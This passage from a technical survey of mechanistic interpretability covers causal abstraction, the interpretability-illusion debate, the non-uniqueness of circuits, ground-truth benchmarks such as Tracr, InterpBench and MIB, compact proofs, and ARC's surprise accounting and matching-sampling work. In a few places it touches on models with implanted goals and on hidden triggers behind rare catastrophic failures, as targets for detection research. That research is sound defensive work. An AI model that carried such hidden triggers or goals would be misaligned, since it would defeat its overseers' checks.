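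The strict version treats every route through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. That makes 26 choices per layer and about 10¹⁷ routes, not counting token positions.

In causal abstraction, researchers make swaps that should change the network's answer. They write down a simple algorithm and match each of its variables to some part of the network's activations. They then give a variable the value it has on another input, make the corresponding swap in the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one inner variable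 records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Here the giver is Kristi, the second, so the answer is "Juana". If the variable's value is taken from a sentence in which the first person gives, the algorithm answers "Kristi", and the network should too after the corresponding swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

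A variable in the proposed algorithm seldom corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers usually search for a direction. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns a rotation φ of the activations h. It replaces a few coordinates of φ(h) with their values from a second input and rotates the result back. Training adjusts φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

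### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Such a search can find a direction that controls the output even though the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit holds x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input. The third carries x to the output. We can patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The runs differ along this direction because of the first unit, but the patch changes both units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, even though the third unit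 did not change.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. A learned direction in one MLP's neurons seemed to carry the order of the names in "John and Mary" sentences, and patching it reduced the score gap by 46.7%. Patching all of that MLP's neurons did not reduce the gap. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the gap by 140.7%, which reverses the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

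Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as a sound explanation. Patching that unit gives an output of 5, but after the removal the output is only 1.8, so a sound explanation also fails the test. They also regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because patching that direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the gap, since a part that shares a signal with others can matter without changing the answer.

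Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test is not enough to reject a direction. The result of patching the whole MLP is stronger evidence against it. Either the MLP doesn't normally pass on the order of the names, or two parts of its activity cancel out. In both cases, an explanation based on the learned direction alone would misdescribe a normal run. The direction could still be useful to someone who only wanted to control the output.

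### Matching a network to any algorithm

A rotation can pick out only straight directions, and networks may store some variables in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map φ can be any reversible function, researchers can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
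- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every output is reachable from every layer.
- The network has enough room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

This works roughly because, if the activations still identify the input, a powerful enough map can compute the answer itself and then set activations that produce it. Researchers then attribute the map's computation to the network.

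The experiments went beyond the theorem by finding matches even in networks that could not do the task. Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name task when the map was flexible. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a proposed circuit unless the map is restricted.

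Sutter and colleagues discuss several limits. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it should, but it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may add something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have such representations. A linear map is therefore a reasonable first choice for language models, but it could miss non-linear representations. Researchers can also limit the map's complexity, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much to allow. The most practical check is to test the map on new material. Its accuracy was low on sentences containing names that were not in its training data, which showed that the match was largely memorised.

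### Several explanations can pass

Even strict limits don't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

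The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates. Starting from algorithms instead, they tested two, and both matched the network perfectly under swaps, in 159 ways altogether. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

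XOR is unusually easy to match because it has only four basic inputs, so a language task should rule out more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were tiny too, and nobody can list all the candidates in a language model.

In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation could not single out one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest combining several kinds of test, or adopting stricter rules that require an explanation to cover all of the network's states and justify every part it leaves out. They also mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the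 same predictions.

An explanation can therefore be useful for some purposes even if it isn't the only one that fits the evidence. If every explanation that fits the evidence predicts the same effect from an intervention, an engineer can rely on that prediction without knowing which explanation is right. But a claim that the model works in one particular way needs evidence against the other explanations. So does a safety claim about unfamiliar inputs, because explanations that make the same predictions on all the tested prompts may make different predictions on new ones.

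### How to check a circuit claim

A reader can save time by starting with the checks that need only the published numbers.

1. Find the exact claim: the behaviour, the prompts, the type of part and the ablation. If the circuit consists of connections, the test should remove connections.
2. Look at faithfulness on prompts that the search did not use, prompt by prompt, with the fully ablated score subtracted. The circuit should also beat others of the same size.
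3. See whether the result survives another reasonable ablation. If it doesn't, the claim holds only for the task that the original ablation defines.
4. Look for missing parts. The researchers should have removed groups of parts from both the circuit and the full model, and searched for the groups that make the two differ most.
5. Check the account of what the parts do. Swaps should work on new names and new wording, and the same procedure should fail on an untrained network.
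6. Ask which rival account would also have passed, and find a prompt or an intervention on which the two disagree. A correct prediction there is worth more than another point of faithfulness.

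## Testing methods on networks whose workings are known

Researchers have no verified explanation of a language model to check a circuit against, so a circuit can pass every available test and still be only one of several explanations that fit. They can, however, try their methods on networks whose mechanisms are known. If a method can't recover a known mechanism, there is little reason to trust it on an unknown one.

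### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 transistors, so a simulator could reproduce the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

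In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not to others. No transistor is specific to a game, though. They belong to general-purpose circuits, such as the ones that add numbers, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this experiment that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

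Other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Splitting the chip's activity into a few underlying signals revealed the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory. But none of the analyses recovered the basic cycle that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out using the registers or the arithmetic unit.

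Interpretability researchers use similar methods: ablation, labels based on what activates a part, and learned dictionaries. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results were poor partly because each game uses many functions at once. Disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can train a small network on just one operation, and the one they have studied most is modular addition.

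### How a small network adds

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly learned to answer the rest too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

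The researchers found that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The output weights use these results to score each possible answer c:

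cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, just short of a full turn at 113. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

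The researchers checked this account against the weights and activations. They used ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, to rebuild the matrix that connects the neurons to the outputs, with an error of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. A weighted sum of the five scores explained 95% of the variation in the outputs, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency.

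The ablations are the best evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation leaves out were slightly harming performance. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. By these measures, the rotation method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still failed on new pairs. The network succeeded on new pairs later, as weight decay (a pressure towards smaller weights) removed the memorised answers.

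These measures could not have forecast the jump, because calculating them requires the frequencies of the finished network. A later theory, which Barez and colleagues describe, explains grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. It predicted that a network could also switch back from the general solution to memorising, and experiments confirmed this.

### Corrections to the standard account

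Other networks may not add in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the rotation method the Clock. They found a second method, the Pizza, in a transformer with fixed attention, which simply averages the points for a and b on the circle. The closer together the two points are, the further their average is from the centre, so the score becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

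The Pizza method struggles with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. When the researchers kept only one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Both accounts described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza networks. Each neuron has a phase φ, which determines the inputs that activate it. Adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, the result is

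∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The trained weights fit this well. The phases are spread fairly evenly, and each neuron's output phase is almost exactly double its input phase, as the formula requires. The researchers also used the account to prove a limit on the MLP's error.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports the same doubling in simpler two-layer networks. It compares the neurons to voters whose votes are noisy. Their phases are spread evenly, so the errors cancel when the network adds the votes. The paper also explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency. Several frequencies compete within the neuron during training, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned wins.

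Researchers now dispute whether trained networks use the Clock at all. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one of the Clock networks that Zhong's team had trained. They found that the values entering the MLP formed a filled disc, as they do in Pizza networks, rather than the circle that the Clock requires. They conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally. But Zhong and colleagues had compared the networks' outputs, which depended on a − b much less in the Clock network than in the Pizza one. Both findings can be right if the two networks start from the same representation but then process it differently.

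The answer also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats all these methods as versions of one algorithm, similar to using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. If this is correct, the number of frequencies should grow only logarithmically with the modulus, and it did in both MLPs and transformers. At this level, the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, but someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong still has to tell them apart.

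Some findings from small networks also apply to much larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research showing that Llama-3.1-8B adds using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model uses the same circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Researchers learned what to look for from the small networks, but the exact mechanism is different, since these periods suit decimal numbers.

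However, researchers also lack ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer, for networks trained on modular addition. They know the task perfectly, but they have had to infer the mechanism, and they have been correcting one another for three years. To test a method against ground truth, they need networks whose mechanism somebody chose.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) converts a short program into the weights of a working transformer, without any training. The program is written in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do. Operations on one token at a time become MLPs, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads. Tracr then assigns the steps to layers so that each step comes after those it depends on.

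One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP first writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages these values over all positions up to the current one. For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two calculated quantities. A researcher who tests a circuit-finding method on this model knows exactly which parts the method should find.

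Compiled models differ from trained ones, though, in that most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Lindner's team tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, much as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. But Gupta's team notes that any part of the model that was entirely zero stays zero after compression.

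### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that follow known algorithms but have trained weights. For 85, the algorithm is a Tracr program, and for the last it is a simplified version of the "John and Mary" circuit. The researchers first assign each step of the algorithm to particular attention heads or MLPs. During training, they replace the value of one step in the algorithm with its value from a different input, make the matching swap in the network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. This forces the assigned parts to carry the right information.

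Training a network only on swaps of the assigned part doesn't stop the other parts from affecting the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2 and the assigned part computes this correctly, while one unassigned part adds x and another subtracts it. The network passes every swap of the assigned part, yet ablating either of the others changes the answer. Gupta's team therefore also swaps the activations of unassigned parts and penalises the network if its output changes. They trained the main networks until they passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

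The researchers then used 16 of the networks to compare methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which patches one connection at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep. Basic attribution patching did poorly, but the version that uses integrated gradients was highly competitive with ACDC. Integrated gradients also improved on basic attribution patching in GPT-2, so the improvement doesn't depend on the artificial training.

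InterpBench specifies which head or MLP carries out each step, but not how the weights inside that component compute it. Training checks the unassigned components only on inputs from the task, so they may affect the output on other inputs. Each network also performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, which makes these networks a poor test for sparse autoencoders. Researchers have instead tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations with known features.

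A score can favour other circuits over the correct one. In October 2026 Geng and colleagues reported that some circuits in InterpBench networks had higher faithfulness than the known circuit of the same size, even though they reproduced less of the network's behaviour.

### Two networks with secret rules

The people who run tests on these collections know the answers. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, instead trained two small networks on labels from rules he had made up and kept secret, and challenged others to recover the rules by examining the networks. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups, and the second, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two groups.

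Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both challenges at a weekend event. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, they give a rule for the image network, and Casper confirmed that the rule was correct. They supported their account of the mechanism with interventions and with causal scrubbing, a test that swaps activations that should be interchangeable under that account.

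They succeeded only partly on the transformer. They explained how the network assigns its labels but didn't find Casper's rule, and argued that nobody could recover it because the network had never learned it. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper counts the challenge as solved with some reservations. The transformer labelled about 97.5% of the test pairs correctly, so a network can agree with a rule on almost all inputs and still use a different one. Casper's rule would therefore have been a wrong description of how this network works.

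A separate analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, described the same transformer rather differently. Because the transformer's mechanism was not known, the secret rule alone was not enough to determine which description was better. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series still running in 2026, has the same limitation. Its readers reverse-engineer a small network trained on a task such as counting the distinct symbols in a list.

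### A common benchmark for language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on language models that nobody built to be understood. Its four tasks include the "John and Mary" sentences and arithmetic, chosen because researchers have studied them so much. It also includes a simple multiple-choice task and a set of school science questions, which researchers had studied less, so that a method can't do well on them just by being tuned to a well-known circuit.

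MIB has two tracks. In the first, a method has to find the circuit for a task, either by submitting circuits of several sizes or by giving every part of the model an importance score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the resulting curve. A method whose small circuits are faithful therefore scores higher than one that needs half the model, and the ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of size.

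The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Each entry names a location in the model and supplies a "featurizer", which converts the activations there into candidate units. The benchmark then changes the unit for the variable and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should.

In the first results, attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep found the best circuits. In the variable track, distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation from examples of the task, did best. SAE latents did no better than plain neurons, meaning the individual entries of the model's hidden vectors. Comparing SAEs with the learned rotation is a little unfair, since SAEs are trained without reference to any task. But plain neurons don't use task data either, and they require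 no training, so the failure to beat them was disappointing for SAEs.

Later in 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition based on MIB. In the circuit track, entrants improved their results by combining several methods and by filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. In the variable track, the largest gains came from featurizers with non-linear functions or small MLPs.

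The second gain may be less of an advance than it looks. The new featurizers may have found variables that a rotation would miss, or they may have computed those variables themselves, as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did. Running the featurizers on models with random weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

These tests supply very different kinds of answer key.

| Test | What researchers know for certain | What they still have to infer |
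|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | The task | The mechanism |
| Tracr | The program and what every weight is for | Whether a method would do as well on trained weights |
| InterpBench | Which heads and MLPs carry each step | How each part does its work |
| Casper's networks | The rule behind the labels | Whether the network learned that rule |
| MIB, language-model circuits | Each circuit's faithfulness score | Which parts belong to the true circuit |
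| MIB, variables | How the answer should change if the model uses the variable | Whether the model uses it |

Language models with implanted goals are like Casper's networks, because researchers know what they trained into the model but not how the model implements it.

### Whether built networks are too tidy

The usual objection to tests like Tracr is that they are too easy, because a compiled network gives each variable its own direction and does only one task, whereas a language model handles thousands of tasks with the same weights. InterpBench partly addresses this objection. Its weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained network. When Gupta's team ablated the parts that ACDC had rejected, the effects on accuracy also tracked those in ordinary networks more closely than they did in Tracr models. Still, these networks are tiny and do one task each, so success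 on them is weak evidence that a method will work on a commercial model.

A method's failure on a known system is more informative than its success. Jonas and Kording admit that a brain is not a processor, but they argue that in many ways the processor should be easier to understand. It is smaller, has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can change any part of it. They therefore see little reason to expect methods that failed on the processor to reveal more about a brain.

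This argument works only when the test is fair to the method. Researchers designed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for activations with superposition, so an SAE that does badly on a compiled model without it may be the wrong tool for that model. The reference answer can also be wrong. Miller and colleagues found that the reference circuit for one compiled transformer was based on a different ablation from the one the search algorithms used. Researchers therefore need to find out why a method failed before they reject it.

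Tests on built networks correctly exposed a flaw in plain attribution patching that also affects its results on GPT-2. The method's poor results on InterpBench fit the known weakness of gradient estimates, which also made it wrongly estimate the effect of an important head in GPT-2. The tests needed little compute, since most of the built networks take between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor.

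## Measuring how much of a network has been explained

A circuit can be correct and still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Knowing that researchers have found a circuit isn't enough to judge whether the unexplained part is negligible or half of what the network does. Faithfulness and loss recovered measure how much remains unexplained, but both depend heavily on the choice of ablation. Some researchers would rather judge an explanation by how much computation it saves. Someone who understands a network should be able to work out its accuracy or failure rate with far less computation than running it on every input.

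### Proving that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They judged each proof by how close the bound was to the true accuracy and by how little computation the proof took. Either goal is easy to achieve alone. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding, but it takes a lot of computation, and a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work.

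They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are all 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. If the others are all 45, it gets more than 99%.

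There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. A proof can avoid checking them all because the head's output is a weighted mixture of what it copies from each number. For the input 10, 30, 50, 20, the simpler versions keep 50 as the largest number and 20 at the end, and fill the other places with 50, 20 and at most one of 10 and 30. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst ordering of each. Its bound is lower than the true accuracy because it counts an input as a mistake if any simpler version fails, even when the network gets that input right.

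To further reduce the computation needed for the proofs, Gross and colleagues had to use the rest of their explanation, such as the finding that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last. They also estimated how many unexplained quantities have to be measured for each proof.

| Proof | Operations | Quantities left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
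| Check every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.31% |
| Use the rest of the explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in their algebra. When two error terms depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each separately can mean assuming the number is 3 in one term and 60 in the other. Rearranging the terms to mostly avoid this inconsistency doubled the bound, so a weak bound may be due to a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation. The bound also depends on the quality of the explanation. Among proofs of the same kind, it was tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, though in the clearest case this accounted for only 41% of the variation.

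### Why unexplained noise weakens the bounds

A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of a network take the worst possible values, whereas an ordinary ablation might use averages. Suppose a network has 100 unrelated errors, each of size 0.1. They will usually partly cancel and add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. Ruling out the worst case requires proving that the errors don't line up, and there may be no short explanation for why they don't.

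Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and a very simple matrix approximates the product well. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Errors could compound further in models with more layers.

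Researchers have extended the method to a few other cases. Gross and colleagues applied it to 604 more networks with lists of different lengths, and Yip and colleagues extended it to an MLP in their proof about modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a test for any mechanistic explanation, in which a verifier program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound.

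### Explanations that need not be proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mainly theoretical research group, supported the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is hard to prove that something lacks structure. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

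ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation. It gives a best guess based on whatever structure someone has pointed out and treats everything else as random. If someone later finds more structure, the guess changes. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. When they read a curve-detecting circuit from the weights between two neurons, they assume without proof that no third neuron cancels the signal, until someone finds one that does.

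For the network that picks the largest number, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that approximates the errors instead of bounding them as the proofs do. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but a heuristic estimate can be too high, so it cannot serve as a guarantee.

### Counting the surprise that remains

Without a proof, researchers need another way to judge whether an explanation is complete. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures everything in bits:

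total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves take the same inputs and feed a final OR gate, and the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits.

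| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits. The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to describe. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.125%. This saves almost exactly 15 bits, so the pattern is real but explains almost nothing on its own. Describing the seven pairs of AND and OR gates takes seven more bits and completes the explanation, because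 it shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true.

Researchers can also use this method to decide when to stop. An explanation is complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the network. A lookup table can therefore be a good explanation of memorised facts if no shorter explanation exists.

However, the totals depend on the set of alternatives, and researchers have no agreed way to choose it. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. Someone who looked at all 15 AND and OR gates before deciding which one to mention should arguably add about 4 bits. In a large network, there are far more ways to choose the set.

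### Competing with sampling

ARC now mostly uses a more practical test. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean, which has an expected squared error of

variance of the output / N.

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), conjectures that every network has a short explanation that would allow the average to be estimated from the weights at least as accurately as by sampling, with the same computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

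The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it can't assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimate that starts at 0, with no explanation for the 1s, can be corrected only for those 100 inputs, so it stays near 0 if there are many more possible inputs. It can reach 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

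ARC wants such estimates for failures too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the combined probability. Someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the three probabilities. This works only if the conditions are independent. If some hidden trigger makes all three true together, the real probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

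An explanation could pass this test by just stating the average. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and limits the explanation to roughly the size of the network so it has no room to store every answer. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so people still have to judge whether a method is really just sampling.

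The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the known distribution of the inputs to calculate how the activations in each layer are distributed, without running any inputs through the network. The method tracks the means, the covariances and some higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve. It uses straightforward algebra to pass these statistics through each weight matrix and polynomials to approximate the nonlinear steps.

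In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events.

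These networks are untrained, so the results show that the estimation method works but not that it can use an explanation. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) matched sampling on other random problems, including logic formulas, but these also have no learned parameters. ARC treats random networks as the base case and hopes to extend the method to trained ones by recording structure as training adds it. In 2025 it reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, as of mid-2026 ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning learned structure into better estimates, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

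A stronger version of the conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling, by a logarithmic factor, is false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this holds for several problems but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample, which ARC published on 4 December 2026. The matching sampling principle is still open, since it only requires the estimator to do as well as sampling.

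### AlgZoo

Trained networks are hard to explain in this sense even when they are tiny. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and report the position of the second-largest. At each step, the network updates its hidden neurons h with the new number x:

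h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

After the last number, a third matrix converts h into a score for each position.

The version for two numbers has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. In effect, it subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign of the result. The subtraction is slightly off for some inputs, so the network errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC derived this rate from the weights; estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that match to within one part in 2,048. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly needed about that much selection to make the coefficients match. ARC also learned from the analysis how to set the weights by hand so that the network never errs.

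| Length of list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete; estimates roughly match sampling |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete; no estimate that matches sampling |

In the largest of the three, ARC understands five neurons fairly well. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and another measures how much the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC used what it learned to build by hand a network that is 99% accurate, but this network has 22 hidden neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons don't correspond to any of them. The approximations also introduce errors that ARC hasn't dealt with. Readers have since described more of the trained network's behaviour, including spirals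 in its activations. But much of this came from watching the network run, and the challenge is to deduce its accuracy from the weights.

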